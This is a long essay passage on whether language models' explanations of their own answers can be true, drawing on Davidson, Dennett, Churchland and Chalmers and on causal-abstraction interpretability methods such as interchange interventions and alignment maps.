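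The two sides have more in common than this contrast suggests. Craver's criteria for a real part include that it can be detected in several ways and can be manipulated, and Weiskopf argues that the elements of good psychological models meet these criteria. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says that much of the dispute depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism", and that no single level of a network is uniquely the mechanistic one.

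If the mechanists are right, Model A's explanation is incomplete but not false, so the dispute matters less than it might seem for judging whether a self-explanation is true. Craver's complaint about filler words is more useful for that purpose. "I processed the request and weighed the options" refers to nothing definite that an experimenter could change, so it would be consistent with almost any finding about the network. That is a reason to give it little credit, whichever side is right about sketches.

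### Ordinary and unusual conditions

Few high-level explanations of complex systems would fully pass Woodward's test. He therefore allows weaker versions, in which the low-level details are irrelevant for almost all of their values, or at least for a range that includes the most likely values. He also thinks it plausible that facts about the brain make a difference to many psychological effects even when the psychological variables stay fixed. If so, an explanation that combined neural and psychological variables would be better than a purely psychological one.

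A self-explanation can likewise be good for ordinary inputs and fail for unusual ones. Suppose Model A has a ninth pattern, which occurs only for comedies in a language that was rare in its training data, and that the model recommends a film with probability 0.1 when this pattern occurs. "Because it was a comedy" would still explain the model's usual recommendations well, but it would mislead a distributor who wanted to know how the model treats films in that language.

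The result also depends on which effect we want to explain. The exact pattern might make no difference to whether Model A recommends a comedy but a large difference to how warmly it describes the film. Model A's explanation would then account for the recommendation but not the tone.

A real network has far too many internal states for researchers to try them all, so they have to infer from a sample which details are irrelevant. If an experimenter had tried only patterns 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 in Model B, the chances would have been at least 0.8 for every comedy and at most 0.2 for every other film, and the explanation would have looked nearly perfect. The two missing patterns, the long comedy and the short film of another kind, are the cases that separate genre from length. A large sample can miss such cases if they are rare, so experimenters have to think of rival explanations and choose inputs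 for which those explanations predict different results.

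## Beliefs and reasons as causes in neural networks

The explanation "I recommended it because it was a comedy" mentions only the film, but it implies that the model took the film to be a comedy, since the genre could affect the recommendation only if the model registered it. Other self-explanations mention such states openly, as in "I thought you wanted something light." For that explanation to be true, the model must have something that counts as a belief, and the belief must have affected the answer. Philosophers have argued over both requirements. According to one well-known argument, nobody has beliefs if minds work like certain neural networks.

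### The reason a person acted on

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for changing their minds. They thought a reason explains an action by showing its point. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

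Davidson called the basic kind of reason for an action a primary reason. It consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch may want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. If he also alerts a prowler he knew nothing about, that attitude and belief are not a reason for alerting the prowler, even though he lit the room and alerted the prowler with the same movement.

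A person can have a reason for an action but perform it for a different reason. Suppose a driver nearing a turn knows he ought to signal, but raises his arm to wave to a friend. The road, the rule and the gesture would be the same if he were signalling, so they can't explain the difference between acting for a reason and merely having it. Davidson thought this difference was causal. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that Davidson's main argument is the lack of any real alternative, so a better account of "because" would weaken it.

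People can be wrong about which reason moved them. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. If only the second desire made the poisoner act but he says he did it out of mercy, his explanation is false, even though he did want to save Charles pain.

Davidson thought that a reason can cause an action even if the laws that cover the two events are neurological or chemical, not laws about reasons. Suppose that a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but we would not look for a law that relates events by the pages they are reported on.

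Something can cause an action without being the reason for it. In another of Davidson's examples, which Speaks discusses, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief caused this, but he didn't choose to do it. So an experimenter who finds that an internal state changed a model's answer has not yet shown that the state was the model's reason for giving it. For example, a state that registers the user's anger might only garble the model's sentences, much as the climber's nerves loosened his grip.

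### Explaining the person and explaining the parts

In 1969, Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining what people do and explaining what happens in their brains and nervous systems. In one of his examples, a woman is in pain and knows where it hurts, and this makes her pull her hand away. Once we have said that, we have said all we can in terms that apply to people. To say more, we have to talk about nerves and muscles, and we can't describe those as being in pain or knowing anything.

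Explanations of the parts may still use psychological words, but to describe what the parts do rather than what the person does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of working memory, in which one component rehearses sounds and another separates relevant information from irrelevant.

Dennett's distinction lets us say that a language model believes the Colosseum is in Rome even if no single attention head believes it. A head can carry information about the Colosseum without having any beliefs about it.

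The distinction doesn't settle whether facts about the parts can count against claims about the whole. *Personal and sub-personal*, a defence of Dennett's early view, holds that mental causes appear only at the level of the person, and adds that Dennett later stopped treating that level as autonomous. But even if that level is autonomous, if an anaesthetic had blocked every signal from the woman's hand, pain was not why she pulled it away.

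### Folk psychology as a theory that may be false

In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory. On this view, people posit beliefs and desires to explain behaviour, much as chemists once posited phlogiston to explain burning. The theory has general laws, for example that people who fear something will happen want it not to happen. It could be false, and if it is false enough, eliminativists are right that there are no beliefs or desires.

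Churchland thought the theory had a poor record because it explained almost nothing about why people sleep, how they learn or what goes wrong in mental illness. He also thought it had hardly changed since the ancient Greeks and fitted badly with neuroscience. He did not deny that it works in everyday life. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes an earlier book in which Churchland called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement".

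Some philosophers answer that folk psychology is not a theory, since people talk about beliefs to warn, promise and congratulate as well as to explain. But if Davidson is right, "I left because I was bored" is a causal claim whatever else people use it for, so it can be false. Churchland's point about sleep is less persuasive, because a theory can be right about beliefs without explaining sleep.

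Even a theory with serious errors may be about real things. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which are nonetheless real. Scientists also once attributed heat to a fluid called caloric, which turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. One has to ask whether anything in the new theory resembles what the old theory described, and they admit that this is a judgment call. An eliminativist therefore has to show that nothing in the brain is enough like a belief to count as one.

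### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues thought that a certain kind of neural network would provide this missing step. They begin with what folk psychology assumes about beliefs. A belief has a content, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and it can cause actions and other beliefs. It is also separate from other beliefs, in that a person can gain or lose it alone, and can act on it while other beliefs play no part. They call these assumptions propositional modularity, and illustrate them with three examples:

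- Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else.
- Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Only the wish to see her assistant makes her go, although without it she might have gone for the e-mail.
- A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that he inferred this from the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both, and that there is normally a right answer.

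They then trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Sixteen input units received the digits and fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. A network of this type typically computes

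h_j = f(b_j + w_1j x_1 + w_2j x_2 + … + w_16j x_16)

y = f(c + v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + v_3 h_3 + v_4 h_4)

where x_1 to x_16 are the digits of the sentence, h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, y is the output, and f squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The w's and v's are connection weights, and b_j and c are biases, which make a unit more or less active whatever its input. Training adjusted these 68 weights and 5 biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in its training set.

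None of the 73 numbers encodes just one sentence. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so changing a weight from either of the first two inputs affects the calculation for every sentence. In a traditional model of memory, each proposition has its own node, and a search can reach one node without activating another. Network A, however, uses much the same weights to answer every question. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs and fur, rather than some other stored information, played a part in a particular answer.

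Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model, the extra sentence would add one node and leave the rest unchanged. But the two networks differed in many places throughout, and no separate part of Network B corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and countless others with slightly different training could too, but Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in their units and weights that all these networks shared. They called the class "chaotically disjunctive", echoing Fodor's phrase about money, and credited him with suggesting this way of making the point.

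The comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences could also have different weights throughout. A more direct test would be to teach "Fish have eggs" to Network A after its training and see whether its other answers stayed the same.

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs. They add that people who are sure there are beliefs may take this as an argument against such models of memory. Their argument also requires that the networks model psychological processes, not the machinery that carries them out. Someone who treats a language model's weights as its implementation, in Marr's sense, can therefore accept that no weight stands for a belief and still look for beliefs at the algorithmic level.

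### Looking for beliefs in larger patterns

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks might store propositions separately in some way that nobody had noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a similar scheme in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but said that critics had to give some reason to expect one.

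Andy Clark thought that networks that seem to have nothing in common in their weights may still share a structure at a higher level. His example was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. Copies trained from different starting points had different weights, but when researchers grouped the patterns of activity in their hidden units by similarity, the groupings were much alike, with vowels separate from consonants. But these groupings describe activity, and Ramsey and colleagues had already argued that a pattern of activity is not a belief, because people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a pattern of activity lasts only as long as the network is processing the sentence.

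Paul Smolensky looked for what the networks share in the weights themselves. A network without hidden units shows the general idea. If p is the list of digits that codes "Dogs have fur", w the list of weights and b the bias, the network classifies the sentence as true when

w · p + b > t

for some threshold t, where w · p means multiplying each digit by its weight and adding the results. All such networks that accept the sentence meet this condition, however much their individual weights differ. It is a lasting property of the weights, as a belief should be. But it does little more than restate that the network accepts the sentence, and it doesn't show how one belief could be active while another is idle.

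Dennett questions whether beliefs need separate structures in the brain. He compares them to patterns in data. In his example, ten rows of ninety dots each alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, so that the rows form black bars. A printer then adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter if there are few enough errors. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the full list.

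Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of every cell over many thousands of steps, or by asking which move would be best for White. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do, but Fodor thought the pattern had to exist more clearly in the brain.

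Dennett's view explains how "it knows where the Colosseum is" could be true of a language model whose weights are as entangled as those of Network A. His view is less helpful with Clouseau. Dennett allows that two observers may see different patterns in the same data and both predict well, with no ground for calling either wrong. If one held that Clouseau relied on the hotel and the other that he relied on the train, there might be no fact about which was right. On Davidson's account, Clouseau's own explanation can be true or false only if there is such a fact.

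Other philosophers define belief by dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, belief requires no particular internal structure, so an AI system with the right dispositions has beliefs. Some versions also require a disposition to have certain conscious experiences, which a machine might lack. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a disposition lasts, as a belief does, but that they can make no sense of the claim that one of a network's dispositions was active in a given answer and another wasn't. Dispositions may therefore be enough for having a belief, but more is needed to explain that a system gave an answer because of a particular belief.

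Some AI systems store beliefs as separate entries outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town, Smallville, where each agent has a file of observations and plans in ordinary English. A program selects the important and relevant entries and gives them to a language model, which plans the agent's day. An engineer could delete one entry and leave the rest. They could also check which entries the program had selected, which would show what information reached the model but not which of it the model used.

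### Separate directions in a network

Researchers can now look for separate states inside the language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) surveys evidence that models represent concepts as directions, which are fixed patterns of proportions across the numbers in a vector. One number can contribute to many directions, but an experimenter can increase the activity along a single direction and see what changes.

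Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The direction was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz cite a standard on which a state represents something only if it helps to cause the relevant behaviour and the system uses it to perform its task. They take these experiments as evidence that the direction is more than a passive correlate.

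These findings weaken the argument from small networks because they show that a state can be spread over a whole layer and still be separate enough for researchers to find and change. But having the concept of a bridge is different from having a belief about a bridge, and activity in a layer is temporary, as it was in NETtalk. Holding a direction at ten times its maximum also shows only how it can affect an answer, which leaves open how it affected any ordinary answer.

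*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reviews experiments on states that are closer to beliefs. In one, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a classifier, called a probe, to detect from the network's activity whether square e4 held a black tile. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The network's state for e4 has a definite content, can change separately from its other states and affects behaviour, but it concerns only the current game.

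In another experiment, researchers located the layers of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted the weights so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is close to giving a network one new belief, but the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome should be able to get from the city to the tower as well as from the tower to the city, so the edit may have changed something narrower than a belief.

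### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a model's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and other attitudes to something that can be true or false. He calls this programme propositional interpretability. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition would not show which attitude the model has. A model that represents an earthquake in Tokyo may believe there has been one, want one, or be supposing one to work out what would follow.

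Some of this information may be recoverable. Chalmers describes work in which researchers use probes to find the names and countries in a text, and then which name the model has bound to which country. This lets them read off "Greg lives in Italy". To tell a belief from a goal, researchers would have to look at how the model uses the proposition. A system that believes there has been an earthquake might send help, while one that wants an earthquake would try to cause one.

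The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a system takes facts about a model's computation as input and lists the model's attitudes over time. In his example, a log for a chess program records the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes.

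He would add two kinds of record. Reason logging would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in forming it, and mechanism logging would show which internal processes were responsible. A log without reason links could list both of Clouseau's beliefs without showing which of them led him to suspect the butler.

No current method comes close to this. Probes usually test for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, and training them requires knowing which of those propositions are true. The methods that found the bridge direction can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they are less suited to finding whole propositions. Chain-of-thought is already in sentences, but it can be inaccurate and leaves things out. Chalmers thinks some notion of goals and models of the world will remain useful for explaining AI systems, even if "belief" and "desire"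 prove too crude. He offers a broader notion of attitude that covers even a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and has a target of 70, so researchers can do this work without first agreeing on whether machines have minds.

### What "Why did you say that?" asks for

One could argue that a user who asks a model "Why did you say that?" usually wants its reasons, and that a record of its activations would answer a different question. Chalmers gives this view some support. He says that an account of the algorithm may predict what a system does better than an account of its beliefs and goals, but that it doesn't explain why the system does it and may miss what similar cases have in common.

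That is a good argument about what the answer should mention, but it doesn't show that the answer can be true whatever happened inside the model. A teacher may ask a pupil why the answer is 12, or why he wrote 12. A pupil who copied from his neighbour can answer the first question correctly by working through the sum. If he gives the same answer to the second, it is false, because the sum isn't why he wrote 12. "Why did you say that?" can mean either question. Someone who wants to check a model's conclusion may need only a good justification, but someone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next case needs the reasons it acted on.

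Suppose a model reads the butler's statement, along with notes saying that the hotel was closed and the train was out of service. It concludes that he is lying and explains, "Because the hotel was closed." That is a good reason, and the model had the information. But on Davidson's view, the explanation is true only if the model's registering that the hotel was closed helped cause the conclusion in the right way. For that to happen, some state in the network must have carried this information.

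An experimenter could replace the state that carries this information with one from a prompt in which the hotel was open. If the model then became less confident that the butler was lying, that would support the explanation. If its answer stayed the same, the explanation might still be true, because the model could have relied on the cancelled train instead, just as Alice might have gone to her office for the e-mail. The experimenter would then have to check whether the information about the hotel reached the parts of the network that produced the original conclusion.

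The network might also combine the two facts so early that no later state carries one without the other. Saying that the model relied on the hotel and not the train would then be wrong, and "His story didn't fit the facts about the hotel or the train" would be a more accurate explanation.

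## Testing whether a network carries out a described algorithm

To test whether a model suspected the butler because the hotel was closed, an experimenter has to replace only one internal state. An explanation that describes a procedure is harder to test, because the experimenter has to check several states and how each depends on the others. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is true of a more detailed system. Roughly, interventions on the description and on the system must have matching effects under a fixed translation between the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as a necessary condition for saying that any system, such as a brain or a network, carries out a computation.

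### The matching condition

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that calculates its value from those of other variables. Both algorithms and neural networks fit this definition. In an algorithm for addition, the variables might be digits and carries, while in a network they are the activities of the units.

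An intervention fixes a variable at a constant value, regardless of its usual causes. In an interchange intervention, that constant is the value the variable takes when the network runs on a different input.

Let L be the network, or low-level model, and H the algorithm, or high-level model. The condition is that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. The symbols mean the following:

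- L_i is the network with intervention i in place.
- Run(L_i) is the list of values that all the network's variables have once it has finished computing.
- τ (tau) translates a list of network values into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
- H_ω(i) is the algorithm with the translated intervention in place, and Run(H_ω(i)) is the list of values that result.

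The test compares two procedures. In the first, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result into the algorithm's variables. In the second, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. If the network carries out the algorithm, both procedures give the same values.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, called constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables. The groups can't overlap, but the translation may ignore some network variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that any such translation can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values that don't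 need separate labels. It compares merging values to treating crimson and scarlet as red when explaining why Yablo's pigeon pecked.

### Two pairs of objects

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it, and some psychologists thought the task required symbols of a kind that neural networks lack.

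The obvious algorithm has three steps. If A₁ and A₂ are the shapes and A₃ and A₄ the faces, each coded as 0 or 1, then

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

where C = 1 means "yes". An engineer could build this from three identical logic gates.

The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and a first layer of four hidden units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

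H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the two shapes match, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. H₃ and H₄ do the same for the faces. A second layer compares the pairs, and the output Y combines the results:

K₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄)

K₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)

K₃ = H₁ + H₂

K₄ = H₃ + H₄

Y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

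The network's answer is "yes" if Y is 0 and "no" if Y is above 0. (The weights that Geiger, Harding and Icard print lack the minus signs before 0.99, but without them the network would answer "no" when both pairs are mismatched. The fuller version in *Causal Abstraction* includes them.)

The translation sets each A equal to the matching x. It sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ = H₂, B₂ to 1 if H₃ = H₄, and C to 1 if Y = 0. It does not use the second layer.

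Suppose the network receives two different shapes and two smiling faces, coded (1, 0, 1, 1). The experimenter replaces the values of H₃ and H₄ with those they take on another input, (0, 0, 1, 0), in which the shapes match and the faces differ. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm changes B₂ from 1 to 0.

| | First input | Second input | First input, with H₃ and H₄ from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
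| H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |

Each input on its own leads to "no", but combining them through the swap leads to "yes" in both the network and the algorithm. If H₃ and H₄ had held only the final answer, replacing one "no" with another would have changed nothing. The 16 possible inputs give 256 ordered pairs to test for swaps of B₂ and 256 for swaps of B₁. The network's output matches the algorithm's in all 512 cases.

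This example also meets Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance. When the faces differ, H₃ and H₄ can be 1, 0 or 0, 1, but the later units use only their sum, so the order makes no difference. If it did, "the faces differ" would not have a single effect, and the matching condition would fail.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of this network by hand so that each comparison would have its own units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

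h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This works for all four inputs, because the sum is 1.88 for the input 1, 1 and at most 1.28 for the other three.

If h₁ stood for the first input and h₂ for the second, replacing h₁ with its value on the input 1, 1 would have the same effect as changing the first input to 1. On the input 0, 1, where the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, this should change the answer to "true". But replacing −0.34 with 0.60, the value of h₁ on the input 1, 1, raises the sum to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

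The information is all there, but at an angle. If we plot h₁ and h₂ as a point on a sheet of paper, the network has turned the original axes by 20 degrees. Turning them back gives

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

and now y₁ equals the first input and y₂ the second. The experimenter rotates the hidden state, replaces y₁, and rotates the state back before the network continues. The hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true", as it should be.

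A function that translates a network's internal states in this way is an alignment map. In a larger network nobody knows the right angles in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns them. It leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged and adjusts only the rotation, until swaps in the rotated space have the effects that the algorithm predicts as often as possible. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

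accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) ÷ (all swaps tried)

A score of 1 means complete agreement. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 0.5. If most swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a map that does nothing will also score well.

They trained a network on the same-or-different task, with lists of random numbers as the objects. With a rotation, the three-step algorithm scored up to 1.00 in the first hidden layer. The best group of unrotated units their search found scored 0.60, and the unrotated grouping closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. Anyone who looked only at separate units would have concluded that the network didn't use the algorithm. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and does all the comparing in the last step, scored about 0.5 with or without a rotation.

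They then took BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second scored a perfect 1.00. But a second rotation split the state that supposedly held this relation into two parts, one for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. By that layer, the network had stored both words but apparently not yet compared them. In the same-or-different network, the state for "these two match" could not be split in this way. If BERT had explained that it first worked out how the two words were related, the perfect score would have seemed to confirm this, even though the second rotation casts doubt on it.

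### When any algorithm fits

Putnam argued in the 1960s that mental states are functional states. In 1988 he argued that this idea is empty if carrying out a computation is defined loosely, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If carrying out a program requires only some mapping from physical states to program states, we can pair the rock's states with the program's states in order. The rock would then count as running the program, and so would almost everything else.

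David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to preserve causal relations. A real computer has parts that correspond to parts of the program's state, and if one part had been different, the later states would have differed in the way the program requires. This is not true of the rock. The matching condition makes this requirement exact by using interventions.

It doesn't remove the problem, because the translation can still do part of the computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the same-or-different task, with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the shapes match, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit calculates in one step from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. The circuit never computes separately whether the faces match. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, and then B₂ is 1 exactly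 when the faces match.

For the first of the same two inputs, D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1. For the second, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0. Setting B₂ to 0 in the first run while keeping B₁ at 0 requires D₂ to be 1, and the output becomes "yes", as the three-step algorithm predicts. All the other swaps also give the predicted output. But the translation did the comparison of the two pairs, and the experimenter wrote the right answer into D₂.

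Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is possible in general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same internal state.
- At every layer, there is some internal state that leads to each possible output.
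- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm for the task, some alignment map makes it fit the network perfectly, at least for swaps between states that real inputs can produce. Two of the assumptions roughly explain why. Since no information is lost, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the internal state. Every output is also reachable, so the map can then replace that state with one that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

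Sutter and colleagues used neural networks that can run backwards as their alignment maps. The task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned, much like the Anna and Tom example. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appeared. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models released with copies saved throughout training. The two smallest models they tested never learn the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. They could also align it with randomly initialised models, which have had no training, with an accuracy of 100 percent.

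On the same-or-different task, a complex map scored over 80 percent on a random network. In trained networks, the three-step algorithm fitted the first layer well and the third layer poorly when the map was a rotation, which suggests that the separate comparisons are no longer available by the third layer. A complex map hid this difference, because with it the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly.

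A random network has no procedure for choosing between Kristi and her friend. If a test gives a random network and a trained one the same perfect score, that score is no evidence about the trained one.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps, which multiply the network's numbers by fixed weights and add them up. This might work, because later layers can easily read information stored linearly, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a fully trained large language model stores in any other way. But researchers have found other kinds of storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences, so allowing only linear maps could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

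The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. It describes maps that join two unrelated directions in a network's internal space, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

An invented adder shows how this happens. Suppose it has already found the sum of two numbers, which it stores as t. It also has a number c, which is 1 if adding the units requires a carry and 0 if it doesn't, but nothing later in the network uses c. A researcher applies the linear map

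u = c

v = t − 10c

and proposes that u is the carry. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and t is 91, so u is 1 and v is 81. For 18 + 11, c is 0. Replacing the first u with the second gives u = 0 and v = 81. Translating back, t = v + 10u = 81, and the adder answers 81. This is just what an algorithm that carries would answer if someone removed the carry. But the adder never used c. The rule that a carry is worth ten is in the map.

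Sutter, Yao and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Rotations had failed to locate a carry in this model, but a slightly more flexible map found a direction that controlled the tens digit as a carry should. When they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8 percent of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. They caution that this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model barely needs the supposed carry to add, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also link the same carry signal to changes other than ten, much as one could replace the 10 in the invented map with a 7.

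In a second experiment, they tested a deliberately nonsensical rule in which male subjects take a singular verb and female subjects a plural one. A linear map found this rule in a model that follows normal English grammar. They also proved, under stricter assumptions, that pure rotations can produce parasites.

A stricter test could ban translations altogether and require each variable in the algorithm to match its own group of the network's original units. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against contrived maps: using non-overlapping groups, penalising maps that assume away real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. A ban on translations would exclude the invented adder and the circuit with D₁ and D₂, but it would also exclude the trained same-or-different network, which fits its algorithm only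 after a rotation.

### Simplicity and new cases

Another reply is that a trivial fit is harmless because it explains nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network does implement any algorithm that some translation fits, since an experimenter can use the translation to control the network. They add that a good explanation is also simple and helps predict what the system will do in untested cases. For example, a child who uses the three-step algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell whether two arrows point the same way.

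This may be a reasonable way to use the word "implement", but it is too loose for judging self-explanations. If the report "I compared the faces" needed only a minimal implementation to be true, any model that solved the task could truthfully claim to have used any procedure that solves it. The test therefore has to include the further requirements.

The simplicity of the map has some value as evidence that a network carries out an algorithm. As the largest Pythia model in the experiments learned the name task, increasingly simple maps were enough to align it with the algorithm, though a linear map came close to a perfect score only after full training. Needing a complex map is therefore some evidence that the network does not carry out the algorithm. But a simple map is not always good evidence that it does, since the map for the invented adder consists of one subtraction.

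Testing on new cases catches a different fault. In the name task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the complex maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names but scored low on names that had not appeared in the examples used to fit the maps. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new cases would not expose the fault in the map for the invented adder, which would work for every sum because c and t are always available. Deleting c does expose it, because the adder still gives correct answers.

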